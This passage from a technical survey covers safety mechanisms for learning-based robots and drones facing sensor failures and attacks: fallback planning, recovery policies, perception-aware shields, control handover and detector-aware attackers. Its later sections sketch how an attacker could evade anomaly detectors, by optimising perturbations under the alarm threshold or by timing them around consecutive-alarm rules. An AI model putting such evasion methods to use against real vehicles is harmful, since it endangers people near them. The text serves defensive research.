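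Stopping is not always safe. In another of their simulations, a drone has to cross a road using its camera, and if the camera fails over the road, landing immediately puts the drone in traffic. Their controller uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead and replans at every step. It accepts an action only if the drone could still reach a safe landing area afterward without the camera. The drone keeps the near side within reach at first, slows down, and crosses only after finding a safe fallback path to the far side.

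A version that planned its fallback only after the failure occurred had to crash-land on the road. A good fallback may therefore require the main policy to behave differently before a failure. The drone simulations used a perfect detector, so they tested the planning separately from detection.

Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024), in *SpecGuard*, add that an attacker may capture a drone that lands during an attack. They train a fallback policy to continue the mission under 12 rules, such as staying within a boundary and above a minimum altitude. When an existing detector raises an alarm, the system identifies the compromised sensor and replaces its reading with an estimate based on earlier states and a model of the vehicle. The fallback policy then takes over until the detector indicates the attack has ended.

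The system was tested in 2,400 simulated missions with drones and ground vehicles. Without protection, every attack led to a rule violation. With the fallback, 13.5% of the intended violations still occurred under large, obvious attacks, and 14.8% under attacks designed to evade detection. The system prevented all collisions and boundary violations under the obvious attacks. A version in which the new policy was always in control did slightly worse, with 14.8% under obvious attacks and 18.7% under evasive ones.

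The tests covered attacks on one type of sensor at a time, so the system always had other readings to rely on. The errors could be large, up to 50 metres for GPS. Dash and colleagues warn that spare sensors may not help, because an attacker can compromise those too.

### Recovery policies

Some systems check the proposed action as well as the observation. *Recovery RL* (2020) trains one policy for the task and another to move the robot away from danger. The recovery policy takes over when a learned critic predicts that a violation is likely. The paper reports 2 to 20 times as many task successes per violation as earlier methods in simulation, and three times as many on a physical robot.

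The critic can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar observations, so *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) uses one that also estimates its own uncertainty. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high. Shithil and Liu tested this on a robot arm learning to insert a USB connector, training each method in three sessions of three hours. The three versions in the table that have a recovery policy all used the same one, trained on 200 human demonstrations.

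| Method | Success rate after training | Unsafe events during training |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 71% | 56 |
| Recovery, ordinary risk critic | 68% | 35 |
| Recovery, new critic, risk only | 66% | 32 |
| Recovery, new critic, risk or uncertainty | 83% | 15 |

The uncertainty check accounted for most of the improvement and did not reduce task success. But when Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, the critic caught only 57% of unsafe runs, down from 82% in familiar conditions. It correctly passed 91% of safe runs. The experiment studied accidents while a robot learns and did not include deliberately falsified observations.

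A recovery policy can also increase failures. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a simulated walking robot with a sufficiently poor recovery controller fell about three times as often during training as one trained with ordinary PPO and no recovery controller.

### Shields under uncertain perception

A shield blocks unsafe actions without first having to detect an abnormal observation. It needs only a list of the safe actions in each state if perception is perfect, but it has to allow for several possible states when it relies on a camera.

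The conformal shield from the 2025 paper replaces the single estimated state with a set of states that has, for example, a 95% probability of containing the true one. It permits only actions that are safe in every state in the set. Suppose an aircraft near the left edge of a taxiway must steer right, and one near the right edge must steer left. If the set contains both positions, the shield blocks every action, and the aircraft needs a separate fallback, such as taking another reading, stopping or calling an operator.

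In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) use probabilities and past observations to block fewer actions. They use labelled data to estimate a range for how often the camera system mistakes each state for each other state. At every step, their shield computes which beliefs about the true state are consistent with these ranges and everything observed so far. It permits an action only if, under all of those beliefs, the action has at least a chosen probability of being safe, such as 90%. If the aircraft is almost certainly near the left edge, the shield can let it steer right.

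When each shield was tuned to minimise failures in 20-step taxiing runs, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, so it completed only 2%. The new shield failed in 32%, got stuck in 46% and completed 22%. Tuning the conformal shield to maximise completions raised them to 25%, but nearly all the other runs failed. A shield can therefore have a low failure rate because it hardly lets the system operate.

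Scarbro and Mangal also searched the estimated ranges for the camera error rates that caused the most failures. On a related version of the task, the new shield's failure rate rose only from 25.5% to 27%, but the share of stuck runs rose from 21.5% to 34.5%. The error rates stayed fixed during each run, so this test was milder than one in which an attacker chooses a new error at every step.

The method's formal guarantee covers errors that change at every step within the ranges, but it weakens quickly with time. If each action has at least a 90% chance of being safe, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$. In the experiment, about 75% of runs at this setting avoided failure. The method is also slow. It was practical on problems with 16 and 50 states but not on those with 82 and 344.

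When a camera-based robot has too many states to list, a predictive safety filter can test each action in a learned world model. Shithil and Liu warn that such a model may predict a safe outcome in situations it has not learned, because it has seen few failures. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) therefore adds an ensemble of predictors to measure uncertainty and sets the uncertainty threshold by conformal calibration over whole runs.

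### Returning control to the main policy

In a traditional Simplex system, the backup controller stays in control permanently once it takes over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). Sinha and colleagues' system works the same way. This is safe if the backup is safe, but one false alarm ends the task. Phan and colleagues add a way to return control to the main controller and retrain it after a mistake. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a system that returns control once it is safe and stable.

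Shithil and Liu return control as soon as the main policy proposes an action that passes both checks. Early in training, this can cause repeated switching near the point of failure, because the main policy steers the agent back toward danger each time the recovery policy steers it away.

Repeated switching can use up a cost budget even if every attack is detected. Suppose the car breaks the speed limit for the five steps that detection takes. The fallback then drives safely for 20 steps before returning control to the policy. An attacker who resumes whenever the policy regains control can repeat this eight times in a 200-step run, for a total cost of 40. If the fallback had kept control after the first alarm, the cost would have been 5.

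Waiting longer before handing back control would reduce this cost, as would setting a lower threshold for returning control than for taking it away. Limiting how many times control can be handed back would cap the damage, but more reward would be lost after false alarms.

The switch can also be abrupt. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes a weighted average of the two controllers' actions instead. This makes the change smoother, but an average of two safe actions can be unsafe. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the averaged action may send the vehicle straight into it.

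### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows the score and the threshold can look for the most harmful observation that does not trigger an alarm:

$$\max_{\tilde s}\; Q_c\left(s, \pi(\tilde s)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde s - s\|_\infty \leq \epsilon, \quad \text{score}(\tilde s) \leq \text{threshold}.$$

If the attacker accounts for the detector, the detector adds another limit on the perturbation. It can still be useful if it rules out the most harmful errors, but testing it against attacks that ignore it will overstate the protection. Researchers in image classification have repeatedly bypassed published detectors by including them in the attack's objective. Attackers can also work around timing rules. If the system requires three alarms in a row before switching to the fallback, the attacker can perturb two steps out of every three.

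The evasive attacks on SpecGuard caused only slightly more violations than the obvious ones, which is encouraging. But those attacks added constant or gradually changing errors to one sensor, and did not search at every step for the error that would most mislead the fallback policy. It is unclear how well a detector would work against the maximum-cost attack on Car-Run, where an error of 0.05 is enough to cause violations.

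Comparing sensors over a longer period can make small errors harder to hide. Suppose an attacker lowers a car's speed reading by 0.05 metres per second and can also shift its position reading by up to 0.05 metres in either direction. After $T$ seconds, the car has travelled $0.05T$ metres further than its speed readings imply. The attacker can hide at most 0.1 metres of this difference by moving the position error from one extreme to the other, which is enough for two seconds. After that, the mismatch between the readings becomes visible and keeps growing. Ordinary sensor drift also produces a mismatch, so the detection threshold would have to allow for it, which would let an attacker hide a smaller error for longer.
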